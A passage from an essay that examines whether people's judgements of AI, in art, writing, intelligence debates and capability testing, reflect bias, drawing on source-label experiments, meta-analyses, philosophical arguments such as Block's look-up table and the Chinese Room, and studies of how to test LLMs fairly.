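Unlike Millet's team, Zhang and colleagues varied the threat themselves. They told 120 students that an illustration company was thinking of buying an AI model. Half learned that the model would help the company's artists and ease their workload, and the others learned that it would replace some of the artists if it did well. All the students then chose the better picture, in several respects, in each of 40 pairs, where one picture was labelled as an employee's and the other as AI's.

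Both groups chose the picture labelled as human-made more often, and the group that read about replacement did so by a wider margin. Changing a few sentences in what people read produced very large differences between the groups in which picture they found more creative (*d* = 1.04) and which they preferred (*d* = 1.26).

The effects may be large because the choices appeared to have consequences. The students in the threat group had just learned that artists could lose their jobs if the AI did well, and the researchers presented the task as a real evaluation for the company. A student who wanted to protect the artists had good reason to vote against the AI, even if they privately thought its picture was better. Losing work to a machine also differs from distinctiveness threat, so the experiment doesn't test what Millet and colleagues proposed.

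In two experiments with about 900 participants each, Raj and his colleagues used a closer measure of attachment, asking whether the author of the text threatened the participants' identity. The answers did not account for the penalty, but authenticity did. This is some of the most direct evidence against attachment as the cause, though people may not recognise or admit that they feel threatened.

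An experiment with AI models suggests that a judge can show the bias without feeling any attachment. *The human-authorship halo* (2025) compared 556 people and 13 AI models as judges of literary style. They read passages by the French writer Raymond Queneau and versions generated by GPT-4, with no labels, correct labels or swapped labels. Both the people and the models favoured passages labelled as human-written, and in a second study the models' bias was 25.8 percentage points. The same features could count for or against a passage, depending on its supposed author.

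A language model has no human status to defend. *The human-authorship halo* suggests that the models learned their bias against machine-made work from human writing and from the human preferences used to train them. If so, the bias may still have begun with pride, but an individual reader could similarly have learned it by hearing often enough that machine art is second-rate.

### Favouring humans or disliking machines

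Most source-label experiments compare a human label with an AI label. This reveals a gap between them but not which label is responsible, as some invented scores show:

| | Human label | No label | AI label |
|---|---|---|---|
| People dislike AI work | 5.0 | 5.0 | 4.7 |
| People favour human work | 5.3 | 5.0 | 5.0 |

The gap is 0.3 points in both rows. In the second row, people rate the machine's work the same as they would without knowing its origin, and give the human extra credit.

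*Human favoritism, not AI aversion* (Zhang and Gosline, 2023) included the missing group. Ten professionals from a leading consulting firm wrote advertisements for products such as an air fryer, and messages for campaigns such as one to get people to wash their hands more often. ChatGPT-4 wrote texts for the same products and campaigns. In a third version, a professional revised or drew on ChatGPT's text, and in a fourth, ChatGPT revised or drew on a professional's text.

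About 1,200 people then rated the texts. Those who didn't know who had written them were more satisfied with texts that ChatGPT had written or finished than with those that a professional had written or finished. Other participants knew how each text was written. Knowing that a professional had written a text without AI raised satisfaction by 0.09 points on a seven-point scale, and raised what people would pay for it by roughly 20%. Knowing that AI was involved had no detectable effect. Even with these increases for human work, the AI texts did at least as well as the professionals' texts.

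Knowing the professionals' credentials was not enough to raise people's ratings. A third group learned who the professionals were but not who had written which text, and they did not rate the professionals' texts any higher. The bonus appeared only when people knew that a human had written the particular text they were reading.

The bonus also disappeared if the professional had used AI. This fits Raj and colleagues' finding that readers mark down a collaboration between a person and AI about as much as work by AI alone. Their experiments compared AI labels with human ones and had no unlabelled group, so part of the "penalty" they found could be a bonus for unaided human work. The two studies' results may also differ because people care less about who wrote an advertisement for an air fryer than about who wrote a poem.

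Favouring humans is still a bias, and attachment to humanity could well cause it. But someone who rates work more highly because a human made it has not underrated the machine if they rate the machine's work as they would without knowing its source.

### When people prefer the machine

Art is only a small part of what machines do. Psychologists use the term algorithm aversion for a preference for human judgement over a computer's, and algorithm appreciation for the reverse. *AI aversion or appreciation?* (2025), a meta-analysis by Xin Qin and colleagues, combines 442 effect sizes from 163 studies with 82,078 participants to examine when each occurs.

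They proposed that people ask whether AI is more capable than humans at a task, and whether the task calls for personal treatment. People preferred AI (*d* = 0.27, 95% confidence interval 0.17 to 0.37) when it seemed more capable and the task did not call for personal treatment. Otherwise, they preferred humans (*d* = −0.50, interval −0.63 to −0.37). MIT Sloan's *Why people favor AI in certain domains but not others* lists forecasting a product's sales and dating a painting as tasks for which people tend to prefer AI. People are reluctant to let AI diagnose skin cancer or recommend films, although it does both at least as well as humans, because they want someone to consider their own case.

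The framework does not rule out prejudice. Coders rated how capable AI seemed at each task, which may differ from how capable it was. If people underestimate AI's abilities, their preference for humans will look reasonable within the framework even though it rests on a mistake. Aversion was also stronger in countries with high levels of education and internet use. This faintly recalls Turing's remark about intellectuals, but a difference between countries is weak evidence about which people within them dislike AI.

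*Not all AI is created equal* (Zehnle, Hildebrand and Valenzuela, 2025) analysed 440 effect sizes from 76,142 participants in studies of how consumers respond to AI. On average, people slightly preferred humans (*d* = −0.21). Results varied so much that another similar study could plausibly find anything from a very strong preference for humans (−1.20) to a strong preference for AI (0.78).

In the same data, people preferred a human expert to AI (*d* = −0.27) but had no preference between AI and a human who was not an expert (*d* = 0.01). When a study presented AI as worse than the human, people strongly preferred the human (−0.53), and when it presented AI as better, the preference was too weak to distinguish from zero (−0.11). So people respond to evidence about performance, but they still preferred the human when the two performed equally well (−0.23). Attachment to human intelligence,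 or a rival explanation, has to account for that remaining preference.

Zehnle and colleagues argue that resistance to AI comes partly from how researchers study it, because the effects shrink as studies become more realistic. The separate measures of realism support this only modestly. The effect was −0.14 in studies that recorded behaviour and −0.23 in those that didn't, and −0.16 with real incentives against −0.22 without. The 21 effects from field settings averaged −0.25, no smaller than the rest. Experimental design seems to matter more. Effects were about twice as large when each participant judged both human and AI as when each judged only one (−0.38 against −0.19), probably because seeing both draws attention to the difference. That may be why the Shanghai students, who saw both labels dozens of times, showed such a large penalty.

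The preference for humans has also weakened, and by different amounts for what people think of AI, how they feel about it and what they do:

| Average *d* (negative means people preferred the human) | Before 2010 | 2010–2014 | 2015–2019 | From 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thoughts | −0.51 | −0.40 | −0.31 | 0.02 |
| Feelings | −0.09 | −0.72 | −0.60 | −0.17 |
| Behaviour | −0.71 | no data | −0.32 | −0.19 |

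The studies end in 2023, so they cover only the beginning of ordinary people's use of LLMs. By then, people on average no longer thought less of AI than of humans, although they still felt less warmly towards it.

Almost all the results differ from what we would expect if attachment to intelligence biased everyone's judgement of machines in the same way. If it did, people would prefer humans at every task, however well the machine performed. The preference would be strongest for tasks that take the most thinking, and among people who felt most threatened. But people are happier to let AI forecast sales than choose a film, even though forecasting takes more calculation.

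Zhang and colleagues found a similar contrast within their own series of studies. They asked 102 students to rate the novelty and usefulness of possible applications for new materials, such as using a clear, flexible resin to preserve flowers. The students rated ideas labelled as AI-generated about as highly as those labelled as human. The usefulness ratings were about five times as likely if the label made no difference as if it did, but for novelty the ratio was less than two. With so few participants, the researchers could have missed a penalty as small as the one Raj and his colleagues found for stories.

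The moderator Millet and colleagues found and the preference for humans that remains when performance is equal are still compatible with a narrower attachment to art and personal understanding. The teenagers in Pan and colleagues' survey likewise saw a bigger difference between humans and AI in feeling than in planning and acting.

### Valuing a work and judging an ability

A person can value a work less because a machine made it and still judge the machine's abilities accurately. People pay more for an original painting than for a perfect copy, but they don't assume the copyist lacked skill. Raj and his colleagues asked people how much they enjoyed a story. No answer could be wrong, because enjoyment may depend on who the reader thinks wrote it. Raj told Dolan that the experiments do not address the quality of AI writing.

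Some people evidently judge the quality of a work separately from its creativity. Micalizzi's Italian study, *Ethics in Creative Production with a Focus on the (Italian) Public's Perceptions*, found that people often recognised AI-generated images and sounds as technically proficient and aesthetically convincing, but rarely accepted them as fully creative. They seem to have used "creative" to describe the maker's intentions and experience as well as the result. That may be a wrong use of the word, but it isn't a mistake about what the system can produce.

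Other ratings are harder to excuse. Zhang and colleagues asked students to rate how refined paintings were, which should depend on the paintings themselves. The students gave lower ratings to those labelled as AI's (*d* = 0.81), although other people who rated the same pictures without labels had seen no such difference. Raj and his colleagues also found a penalty when they asked about objective quality and coherence. These judgements look unfair by the working test, because readers had the whole text and the author's name could add little evidence about its coherence. Even so, the error concerns individual pictures or stories, and participants were not asked to estimate what AI could do in general.

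Researchers could ask for that estimate directly by showing people a human story and an AI story, correctly labelled, and paying them to predict what share of readers would prefer the AI story without knowing who wrote either. Someone who dislikes AI fiction but knows how good it is would predict accurately. If people with strong beliefs about human uniqueness predicted too low a share, and others did not, their attachment would be a likely reason they misjudged the machine's ability.

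## Is it a bias to hold a machine's workings against it?

Unlike most readers who mark a story down for its AI label, many of the philosophers and scientists who doubt that LLMs are intelligent know a good deal about how these systems work. Their stated reason is how the systems work or how engineers built them. To decide whether they are biased, we have to ask what we can infer about a machine's abilities from its workings.

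### Judging machines as we judge people

One charge of bias appears in *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?* (2026), a *Nature* comment that Belkin wrote with two philosophers and a linguist. Chen, Belkin and colleagues argue that current LLMs have general intelligence by a common informal definition, on which a system qualifies if it can do almost all the cognitive tasks a human can. When we assess other people, they write, "we do not attempt to peer inside their heads" (quoted by Daily Nous in *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*). Instead, they say, we go by how people behave, converse and solve problems. No single test is decisive, but evidence accumulates, and they want us to judge machines in the same way.

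Johnson describes the three levels of evidence that Chen and colleagues use. The lowest is basic literacy and adequate conversation. The next requires expert work, such as a gold-medal score at an olympiad or doctoral-level problem-solving in several fields. The highest requires revolutionary discoveries, which very few people ever make. Chen and colleagues say that leading LLMs have reached the first two levels, and that we credit individual people with general intelligence on much weaker evidence.

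Chen and colleagues also try to separate what intelligence requires from what humans happen to have. Critics object that LLMs have no body, but people would call an alien intelligent if it spoke to us only by radio. Critics also object that LLMs need vast amounts of data, while children learn a concept from a few examples. Chen and colleagues answer that a chess master who took ten years to reach that standard plays as well as one who took a year.

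Some readers of Daily Nous thought the charge of bias was unfair. Will Conner pointed out that people who think general intelligence requires a body may mean that it requires adapting to feedback from one's surroundings, and that many of them call some molluscs intelligent. Octopuses can meet this requirement, so it isn't human-centred, though it may be mistaken. Daniel Story added that the comment's own definition of general intelligence is human-centred, since it refers to what humans can do, and some of that involves moving about.

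The chess master example addresses only part of the objection about data. Once we know how well two people play, we learn nothing more about their strength from how long they trained. But we seldom know a machine's ability that completely. If we have only a set of exam answers, the amount of text the machine was trained on matters, because it affects how likely it is that the questions were in that text.

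### An unfamiliar way to add

In a paper published in *Computational Linguistics* in March 2026, Millière and Rathkopf call one form of the bias mechanistic chauvinism. It is the assumption that any real difference between an LLM's method and the human one shows that the LLM's method lacks generality, even when the LLM does the task as well as people do or better. They give the example of a model that has learned a general procedure for addition that differs from the human one. They argue that if the procedure works on sums that are new to the model, the model can add, however strange the procedure looks to us.

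Researchers have found a real network like this. Neel Nanda and colleagues trained it on modular addition, in which numbers wrap round like the hours on a clock, so that 9 + 5 = 2. When they took the network apart, as Gilestro recounts, they found a small algorithm based on trigonometry. The idea is to treat each number as an angle. On a twelve-hour clock each hour is 30°, so 9 becomes 270° and 5 becomes 150°. Together they make 420°, which is one full turn plus 60°, and 60° is two o'clock. The network combined its angles using identities such as

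cos(*x* + *y*) = cos *x* cos *y* − sin *x* sin *y*.

Nobody teaches children to add like this, but the method works for every pair of numbers.

Early in its training, the same network had only memorised the sums in its training data. A critic who said then that it couldn't add would have been making a correct objection to its workings, but the same objection would have been wrong once the network had developed the general method. Researchers can tell the two stages apart by testing the network on new sums and examining its internal calculations.

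Millière and Rathkopf accept that research has to begin with human abilities, since humans are the only undisputed example of thinking with language, but they object to making the human version a requirement. If we define understanding partly by the biology that produces it in us, then it follows from the definition that a silicon machine can't understand anything, and we will have concluded this without examining any machines.

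### The giant look-up table

In a comment at Daily Nous, the philosopher Tim Maudlin argued for taking a machine's workings into account. In principle, a big enough look-up table could handle any task that consists of answering typed questions in writing, because it would store a reply to every possible input. According to Maudlin, nobody would call such a table at all intelligent, so doing the tasks can't be enough for intelligence.

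The philosopher Ned Block, in *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), had described how such a machine could work. Programmers list every possible typed conversation of up to an hour in which one party's replies are all sensible. A judge types a sentence, A. The machine finds the listed conversations that begin with A, picks one at random and types its second sentence, B. When the judge answers with C, the machine picks a conversation that begins with A, B and C, and types its fourth sentence. The machine can reply sensibly to anything, but Block says it "has the intelligence of a toaster", because even its clever puns are ones the programmers thought of.

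Nobody could build this machine. A conversation of only 100 words, each from a vocabulary of 10,000, could be any of 10,000¹⁰⁰ = 10⁴⁰⁰ strings of words. Even if only one string in a billion billion made sense, the machine would have to store 10³⁸² conversations, and the observable universe has only about 10⁸⁰ atoms. Maudlin considers the size irrelevant, because the example only has to show that an unintelligent process could produce the right behaviour.

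Block objects to one kind of process, in which a machine only echoes intelligence that somebody else has already exercised. He compares such a machine to a man who plays two chess grandmasters at once by copying each one's moves against the other. He does not object to a machine just because it works differently from us. He imagines Martians who write for our journals and enjoy our films, but whose minds work on different principles, and says that denying their intelligence would be "crude human chauvinism". A machine that engineers had equipped to learn and solve problems would have intelligence of its own, just as children do even though their parents produced them.

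Millière and Rathkopf also say that a network relying on a table of memorised sums would not be competent at addition, so neither side thinks that workings are irrelevant. But a table of sums fails on any sum it lacks, and an ordinary test will expose this. Block's table has no gaps, which is why he thinks we would have to look inside the machine. *Behaviorism and psychologism* disputes this and argues that the machine's linguistic behaviour, not its inner process, reveals its lack of intelligence. Either way, Block's machine would be capable of conversing for an hour, if capability means reliable results.

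An LLM is not a table of this kind. Gilestro compares Llama 3.1 70B, which takes up about 140 gigabytes, with the 4 to 15 terabytes of text it probably learned from. The model is 30 to 100 times smaller than the text, so it can't have stored all of it, let alone every possible conversation. It may still have memorised particular passages, including exam questions. Compressing text also doesn't require understanding, since any file-compression program can do it.

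Some researchers have looked inside language models to find out what they do. In an experiment that Gilestro describes, Kenneth Li and colleagues trained a model only on lists of moves from the board game Othello. They could then work out the board position from the network's internal activity, although it had never been shown the board. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that such models only register which symbols tend to follow which. A sceptic can answer that the network tracked the board because doing so helps it predict the next move, and that this falls short of understanding.

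Maudlin's wider point doesn't depend on LLMs being tables. When a person answers well, the best explanation is usually that they are doing what we do when we answer well, and we accept that explanation partly because we know they have a brain like ours. We don't know this about a computer. Maudlin compares this to shopping for fruit. A glance is normally enough to tell that something in a grocery store grew on a plant, but a shopper who learned that many people were making convincing imitations would be right to stop trusting a glance.

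Gilestro agrees that a system's origin is evidence, and thinks many people would be more willing to call one of our LLMs intelligent if it had turned up in an alien probe with no record of how it was made. Maudlin would likewise be more willing to attribute intelligence to a silicon-based alien, which presumably evolved somewhat as we did. They disagree about how far good performance can make up for an unpromising origin. Maudlin answered "No, of course not" when another reader asked whether any machine could do its tasks so well that Maudlin would call it intelligent on that basis alone.

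The look-up table shows that output alone can't prove intelligence, because an unintelligent process might have produced it, but not that output can never make intelligence more probable. Maudlin also says LLMs prove that an unintelligent system can give good answers without being larger than the visible universe. This assumes that LLMs are unintelligent, which is the point in dispute.

### How much can one result count?

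Some invented numbers show how a machine's origin and its results can both count. Suppose that, knowing how engineers built a certain system, we think there is a 10% chance that it has some general ability, such as the ability to reason about unfamiliar problems. It then passes a test that it may have seen in training. We think it would pass with probability 0.8 if it had the ability and 0.6 if it didn't. By Bayes' rule, the probability that it has the ability becomes

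(0.10 × 0.8) / (0.10 × 0.8 + 0.90 × 0.6) ≈ 13%.

The test has hardly changed our opinion. Next, the system proves a statement that nobody had proved before, and a proof-checking program confirms every step. We think a system with the ability would manage this with probability 0.5, and one without it with probability 0.01. The probability is now

(0.129 × 0.5) / (0.129 × 0.5 + 0.871 × 0.01) ≈ 88%.

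What we knew about the system's origin affected the calculation twice. It gave us a low starting estimate, and it made us expect the system to pass the test even without the ability. Both uses are legitimate, and neither cancelled the evidence from the proof. Someone more suspicious might start at 1%. The same two results would raise their estimate to about 40%, and another equally surprising proof would raise it to about 97%.

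Knowing how a machine works can also weaken the evidence from a result that looks impressive. Suppose we learn that engineers designed the system to search for proofs. We might then think it had a 25% chance of finding this one without general ability. The proof would raise the probability of general ability from 13% to only about 23%. People who knew how Deep Blue worked had a similar reason not to infer much from its chess.

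No result can change a person's mind if they think every result is exactly as likely without the ability as with it, or if they start at zero. In the first case the two probabilities cancel, and they stay at 10%. In the second they stay at zero, because multiplying zero by anything gives zero. Starting at zero is reasonable for Block's machine, since we know exactly what happens inside it. We know much less about LLMs. Leon Bergen told Johnson that researchers have succeeded in building very capable systems without understanding why they succeeded. Anyone who starts at zero for an LLM therefore needs an argument that covers every possible program.

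### The Chinese Room

Searle (1980) made an argument of that kind in *Minds, Brains, and Programs*. He was responding to programs by Roger Schank and colleagues at Yale that answered questions about short stories. In one story, a man is served a burned hamburger and storms out of the restaurant without paying. Such a program could answer as a person would when asked whether the man ate the hamburger, even though the story doesn't include this information.

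Searle, who knew no Chinese, imagined being locked in a room with batches of Chinese writing and a set of rules in English. The rules tell him which symbols to hand back in response to which others, and he identifies the symbols only by their shapes. Unknown to him, the people outside call the batches "a story" and "questions", and they call the symbols he hands back "answers". He becomes so good at following the rules that his answers are indistinguishable from a native speaker's, but he doesn't understand a word of them. Searle argued that a computer running the same program has nothing he lacks, so it understands nothing either, and he concluded that running a program is never enough for understanding.

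According to the systems reply, Searle is only one part of a larger system that includes the rules, the stored symbols and the paper he works on. The whole system may understand Chinese even though he doesn't. Searle answered that he could memorise the rules and do every step in his head. The whole system would then be inside him, and he still wouldn't know that the story was about a hamburger. Defenders of the reply can say that his head would then contain two systems, one that understands English and another that understands Chinese. Searle thought this begged the question, because the only reason to believe in the second system was that it gave the right answers.

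Gilestro sides with the systems reply, arguing that no single neuron understands language but a brain does. This is a good answer to anyone who infers that a whole can't understand because its parts don't, but it doesn't show that the room, or any other particular whole, understands.

The dispute matters less for judgements of capability than its fame suggests. Searle stipulates that the room answers as well as a native speaker, so accepting his argument gives nobody a reason to expect worse answers from a machine. He also regarded brains as machines, and allowed that another machine with the same causal powers would think too. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Chinese Room Argument* lists among the standard responses an "Other Minds Reply" that resembles Chen and colleagues' argument. On this view, we credit other people with understanding because of how they behave, so we should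 do the same for machines. Searle answered that he was asking what understanding is, not how we detect it in others.

### Agency without intelligence

In *AI as Agency Without Intelligence*, the philosopher Luciano Floridi (2023) also grants that LLMs have extraordinary abilities. He finds the comparison with parrots only partly helpful, because LLMs restructure what they have learned in new ways. But he argues that they work statistically, "on the formal structure, and not on the meaning" of texts. In his view, engineers have separated the ability to act successfully from the need to be intelligent.

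Gilestro reconstructs the argument like this:

1. Intelligence requires processing meanings.
2. LLMs process only the form of a text, and not its meaning.
3. Therefore LLMs are not intelligent.

The conclusion follows from the premises. Gilestro complains that nothing an LLM does could count against the second premise, since a defender can attribute any good answer to sophisticated statistics. The thesis would then be true by definition, and no experiment could test it.

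Floridi's editorial is somewhat more open to evidence, because it cites failures that anyone could check. ChatGPT struggled with simple mathematics and with the numbers in crochet patterns. It also answered foolishly when asked for the name of Laura's mother's only daughter, and Floridi presented this as an illustration of a mechanism that understands nothing of what it processes. If failing such a question is evidence that a system lacks understanding, answering it correctly should be evidence against that. Gilestro observes that later systems overcame several of these weaknesses, and that critics kept the same verdict but based it on the systems' mechanism instead of their performance.

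Floridi could reply that a claim about what intelligence is doesn't need an experiment, any more than the claim that bachelors are unmarried does. That would be a fair defence, but the thesis would then place no limit on what LLMs can do. Moritz College of Law's lecture notice *Artificial Intelligence is Not Intelligent* makes the same point, describing systems that solve problems and shape outcomes without any understanding. The other half of the thesis is also open to dispute. Van Lier (2023), in *Understanding Large Language Models through the Lens of Artificial Agency*, denies that LLMs lack intelligence but questions whether they are agents.

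### Rating the news

In *The simulation of judgment in LLMs*, Loru, Nudo and colleagues (2025) studied how LLMs reach their verdicts. They gave six models the homepage text of 2,286 English-language news sites and asked whether each site was reliable. They compared the answers with ratings from NewsGuard, whose expert assessors follow fixed criteria. NewsGuard rated 1,188 of the sites reliable and 1,098 unreliable. The models agreed with NewsGuard on 85% to 97% of the unreliable sites but did worse on the reliable ones. GPT-4o mini wrongly rated 32% of the reliable sites unreliable, and Llama 4 Maverick 35%. Llama 4 Maverick therefore agreed with NewsGuard on at most about 80% of all the sites.

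Loru and colleagues also tested models with only a site's web address. They scored the results with F1, which combines the share of a model's positive verdicts that are right with the share of true cases it finds. A perfect score is 1. Gemini scored 0.78 from the address alone and 0.86 with the homepage, while GPT scored 0.77 and 0.79. A model that gave the same answer for every site would have scored no more than about 0.68. The models evidently already had information about many of the outlets.

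A separate experiment compared people with a system built on Gemini 2.0 Flash. Fifty volunteers in Rome, with no training in assessing sources, each judged six Italian news sites after browsing the homepage and up to two articles. The Gemini system followed the same steps. On the 27 sites that both could assess, the people's verdicts did not meaningfully agree with NewsGuard's. The Gemini system identified every unreliable site but had trouble recognising reliable ones, and it rejected 77% of the sites people accepted.

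Loru and colleagues suggest that the models may rely on associations between words instead of reasoning about context. They coined the term "epistemia" for the illusion of knowledge that arises when plausibility replaces verification. Gilestro accused their paper of a double standard, because their only comment about the people was that they used "different and less consistent indicators".

Gilestro's summary makes the machines look better than they were. It sets their figure of 85% to 97% beside people's chance-level performance, but the figure covers only unreliable sites, so a rater who called every site unreliable would score 100%. It also comes from different models judging different sites in another language.

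The complaint still has some merit. The volunteers and the Gemini system both ranked factual accuracy first among six criteria for judging a site. Loru and colleagues write that the volunteers' choice "likely reflects deliberative reasoning", but attribute Gemini's to word associations from its training. They had indirect evidence about the models, which had listed keywords to explain their ratings, but no comparable evidence that the volunteers had deliberated. The volunteers' verdicts show little sign of it. Gemini also gave weight to whether a site discloses its owners, as professional fact-checkers do, while the volunteers paid more attention to tone and style.

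Loru and colleagues could answer that they were studying how the models judge, not grading them. They say that people often rely on surface cues too, and that their sample was too small to generalise from. They also found a drawback to the models' method. Among the sites NewsGuard considered reliable, the models wrongly rejected right-leaning ones more often than the rest, probably because extremist language and misinformation often occur together in the training data. A model that does this can agree with experts about most sites and still be unfair to one group of them.

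The result from web addresses is harder to interpret. It may mean that the models repeat an outlet's reputation without assessing what it publishes. But reputation is sensible to consider, and a Scientific American article about a similar test with headlines includes expectations about the source among the things human readers bring to a claim. Treating this as judgement in people but as mere recall in machines would be inconsistent. A model would deserve the criticism if it still trusted a respected newspaper's address after someone had filled the page with invented stories.

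*Epistemological Fault Lines Between Human and Artificial Intelligence* (2025), which Walter Quattrociocchi of the same team co-wrote, makes the broader claim that LLMs complete patterns and do not form beliefs or models of the world. The Othello network is evidence against the claim about world models, at least for a world as small as a game board. Loru and colleagues' conclusion about how LLMs rated the news is itself an inference from behaviour, because they relied on the LLMs' verdicts and keywords and did not examine their internal activity.

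## What does a fair test of a machine unlike us look like?

Researchers can interpret only parts of an LLM's internal workings, so most claims about what LLMs can do rest on tests. AI researchers often borrow tests that examiners and psychologists designed for people. Such a test can make a machine look more or less able than it is.

### When failure doesn't show inability

Millière and Rathkopf use the term auxiliary oversight for assuming that a machine lacks an ability because it failed a test of it. They illustrate this with a student who can't solve a maths problem in her head but may solve it with pen and paper. They also mention the mirror test, in which a researcher marks an animal and watches whether it uses a mirror to find and remove the mark. An animal that leaves the mark alone may not recognise itself, or it may not care about the mark.

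Some tests demand something besides the ability in question. In 2024, Hu and Frank compared two ways of finding out whether a language model has learned that "every child has studied" is grammatical and "every child have studied" is not. The obvious way is to show the model both sentences and ask which is better. The alternative is to ask nothing and look at the probabilities the model assigns. A language model calculates how likely each word is, given the words before it, and multiplying these figures gives a probability for the whole sentence:

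P(sentence) = P(word 1) × P(word 2 | word 1) × P(word 3 | words 1 and 2) × …

Suppose a model gives "has" a 2% chance of following "every child" and "have" a 0.1% chance. If the rest of the sentence is equally likely either way, the model assigns the correct sentence 20 times the probability of the incorrect one. It has learned the rule, even if it picks the wrong sentence when asked. Many fluent speakers would also struggle with questions about grammar. Hu and Frank found that comparing probabilities often gave better results than asking. The models in their experiment were small, and today's systems answer such questions easily, so the result is now mainly of historical interest.

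A test may also limit how much calculation a model does before it answers. If an LLM has to answer at once, it performs only a fixed number of steps, which is too few for many problems that must be solved step by step. Writing out its reasoning first gives it more steps. In 2025, Geiping and colleagues got a similar improvement without any writing, using an experimental model that can repeat an internal calculation as often as the experimenter chooses before it produces a word. One task described someone who was making lamps by putting glow sticks in jars and had to switch to larger jars. The model had to fill in what had been too big. After a few repetitions it rated "jars" more likely, but after more repetitions, with no retraining, it rated the correct answer, "glow sticks", more likely. A report that a model can't do something should therefore state how much calculation the testers allowed.

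Comparisons between people and machines are misleading when the two get different preparation. In 2022, Lakretz and colleagues found that people did better than language models on sentences with clauses inside other clauses, such as "the keys that the man beside the doors is holding are rusty", where "are" has to agree with a noun much earlier in the sentence. But the people had received instructions, training and feedback, while the models had received only the sentences. In 2023, Lampinen put a few examples in the models' prompts, and the models did as well as the people or better, even on sentences with deeper nesting than the people had faced. Those models are long obsolete, but it is still easy to make the same mistake when testing newer ones.

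*CogGym* (2026) converts published psychology experiments into a standard form for testing models. The conversion might change how anyone would answer, so the researchers gave the converted experiments to new groups of people. On average, the new participants' answers accounted for 84% of the variation in the original participants' answers (*R*² = 0.84), compared with 62% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. The conversion can therefore explain only part of the difference between the model and the original participants.

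Parts of a network can also interfere with one another. For a time during training, the network that learned to add by trigonometry had both its general method and a store of memorised sums. The memorised answers made its results on new sums worse until further training removed them.

Someone defending a machine could blame every failure on side demands. To prevent this, Millière and Rathkopf require that the demand really lowers performance and is separate from the ability being tested. People can disagree about whether a demand is separate, as they did in a dispute over analogies. In 2023, Webb and colleagues reported that GPT-3 matched or beat people on problems such as "if abc changes to abd, what does pqrs change to?" In *On Evaluating Cognitive Capabilities in Machines (and Other "Alien" Intelligences)*, the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell reports that she and Martha Lewis shuffled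 the order of the alphabet or replaced its letters with symbols such as % and &. People did about as well as before, but GPT models did much worse. Lewis and Mitchell concluded that the models lacked a general ability to reason by analogy.

Webb and colleagues replied that finding the next letter in a shuffled alphabet requires counting positions, which LLMs did badly unless they could run code. Millière and Rathkopf think this could explain the gap. But working out what comes next is arguably part of seeing the analogy, and people managed it. A researcher could settle whether counting was the obstacle by labelling every letter in the shuffled alphabet with its position and checking whether models then solved the problems.

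### When success doesn't show ability

Mitchell worries more about tests that make machines look too capable. Even if the exact questions were not in a model's training data, similar ones may have been, and the model may be able to piece together an answer from those. The computer scientist Subbarao Kambhampati calls this "approximate retrieval". The questions may also contain accidental clues that let a model take a shortcut to the right answer.

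A model may avoid all these problems and still do worse in real use than on the test. Psychologists say a test has construct validity if it accurately measures the wider ability it is meant to measure. Medical exams, for example, may have construct validity for medical students but not for LLMs.

Mitchell's group found that models sometimes gave right answers for the wrong reasons on a set of puzzles called ConceptARC. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, and the solver must work out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid. The rules use simple ideas such as inside and outside, or horizontal and vertical. The researchers asked people and three reasoning models, including OpenAI's o3, to state the rule as well as produce the grid. When their grids were correct, people stated the intended rule about 90% of the time and the models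 about 70%.

The models received the grids as rows of numbers, each standing for a colour. In one puzzle about orientation, Gemini came up with a rule about the numbers themselves that fitted all the examples but produced the wrong grid. People could not have found this rule, since they saw only colours.

Mitchell concludes that counting only correct grids overstates how well these models reason abstractly. That seems right when a model's rule doesn't fit the examples. A rule that fits them but isn't the intended one is harder to fault, because the puzzle doesn't rule it out and a model that receives only numbers has no obvious reason to ignore their size. Marking it wrong just because no person would think of it would be mechanistic chauvinism. A fairer objection, which researchers can test, is that such a rule will probably fail on other puzzles about the same idea.

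The same study also gave an example of a test understating ability. The models did badly when given pictures instead of numbers, but they sometimes stated the intended rule and then got the grid's dimensions wrong.

### Controls from the study of babies and animals

Babies and animals can't explain their answers, so the psychologists who study them have had to get good at ruling out other explanations. Mitchell's main example, apart from Clever Hans, is a dispute about whether babies prefer helpful characters. In a 2007 experiment, infants watched a wooden circle with googly eyes try and fail to climb a hill. In one scene a triangle pushed it to the top, and in another a square pushed it down. Almost all the infants then reached for the triangle. The researchers had run controls for simpler explanations, such as a preference for upward movement.

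In 2012 a second team noticed that the circle bounced when it reached the top, and made new versions in which it bounced at the bottom instead, or in both places. Infants preferred the character from the scene with the bouncing, and split evenly when the circle bounced in both scenes. The original paper's first author replied in 2015 that the new scenes may have hidden what the circle was trying to do. In 2024, researchers at 37 laboratories repeated the original experiment with many more infants and found no significant preference for the helper.

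Mitchell thinks tests of AI need the same persistent doubt, and proposes six principles. Researchers should be aware of their tendency to see human traits in the systems they test, and should run controls for explanations other than the one they favour. They should vary the questions, examine how the system reaches its answers, and distinguish performance from competence. They should also study errors and publish negative results.

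An LLM is in some ways easier to test like this than a baby. A researcher can change one word at a time and ask the same question a thousand times without the LLM remembering earlier attempts. But the dispute about the circle and triangle lasted 17 years, and developers replace LLMs within months. By the time anyone finds the equivalent of the bouncing, the model may no longer be in use.

### Strange intelligence

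Even a sound test of one ability doesn't settle how intelligent a machine is in general. Chilson and Schwitzgebel reject the common picture of intelligence as a single scale, with chess programs near the bottom, humans some way up and superintelligent machines at the top. They define intelligence as the capacity to use information to achieve goals in various environments, and consider it more general when it covers a wider range of both. Every known creature does well in only some of the countless possible goals and environments. For example, people can't calculate a hundred digits of pi in their heads, and almost any human plan would fail in the deep sea.

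Chilson and Schwitzgebel call the human pattern of strengths and weaknesses "familiar intelligence", and expect AI to have "strange intelligence", meaning strange only in comparison with ours. It may be far better than people at some things and far worse at others, and may combine brilliant insights with mistakes that few people would make.

To place such a system on one scale, someone has to decide how much each ability counts. Say a person scores 30 out of 100 for proving theorems and 95 for interpreting pictures, while a program scores 90 and 40. If theorems make up a share *w* of the total, their overall scores are

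30*w* + 95(1 − *w*) for the person, and

90*w* + 40(1 − *w*) for the program.

The program scores higher overall if *w* is above about 48%, and the person does if it is below. We can't tell from the scores which weight is correct, and a realistic comparison would need weights for thousands of abilities. This is why Chilson and Schwitzgebel regard "human-level" as a vague standard. They also doubt there is a principled reason to use humans as the standard, since apes presumably have general intelligence too, even though they are bad at human tasks such as spelling.

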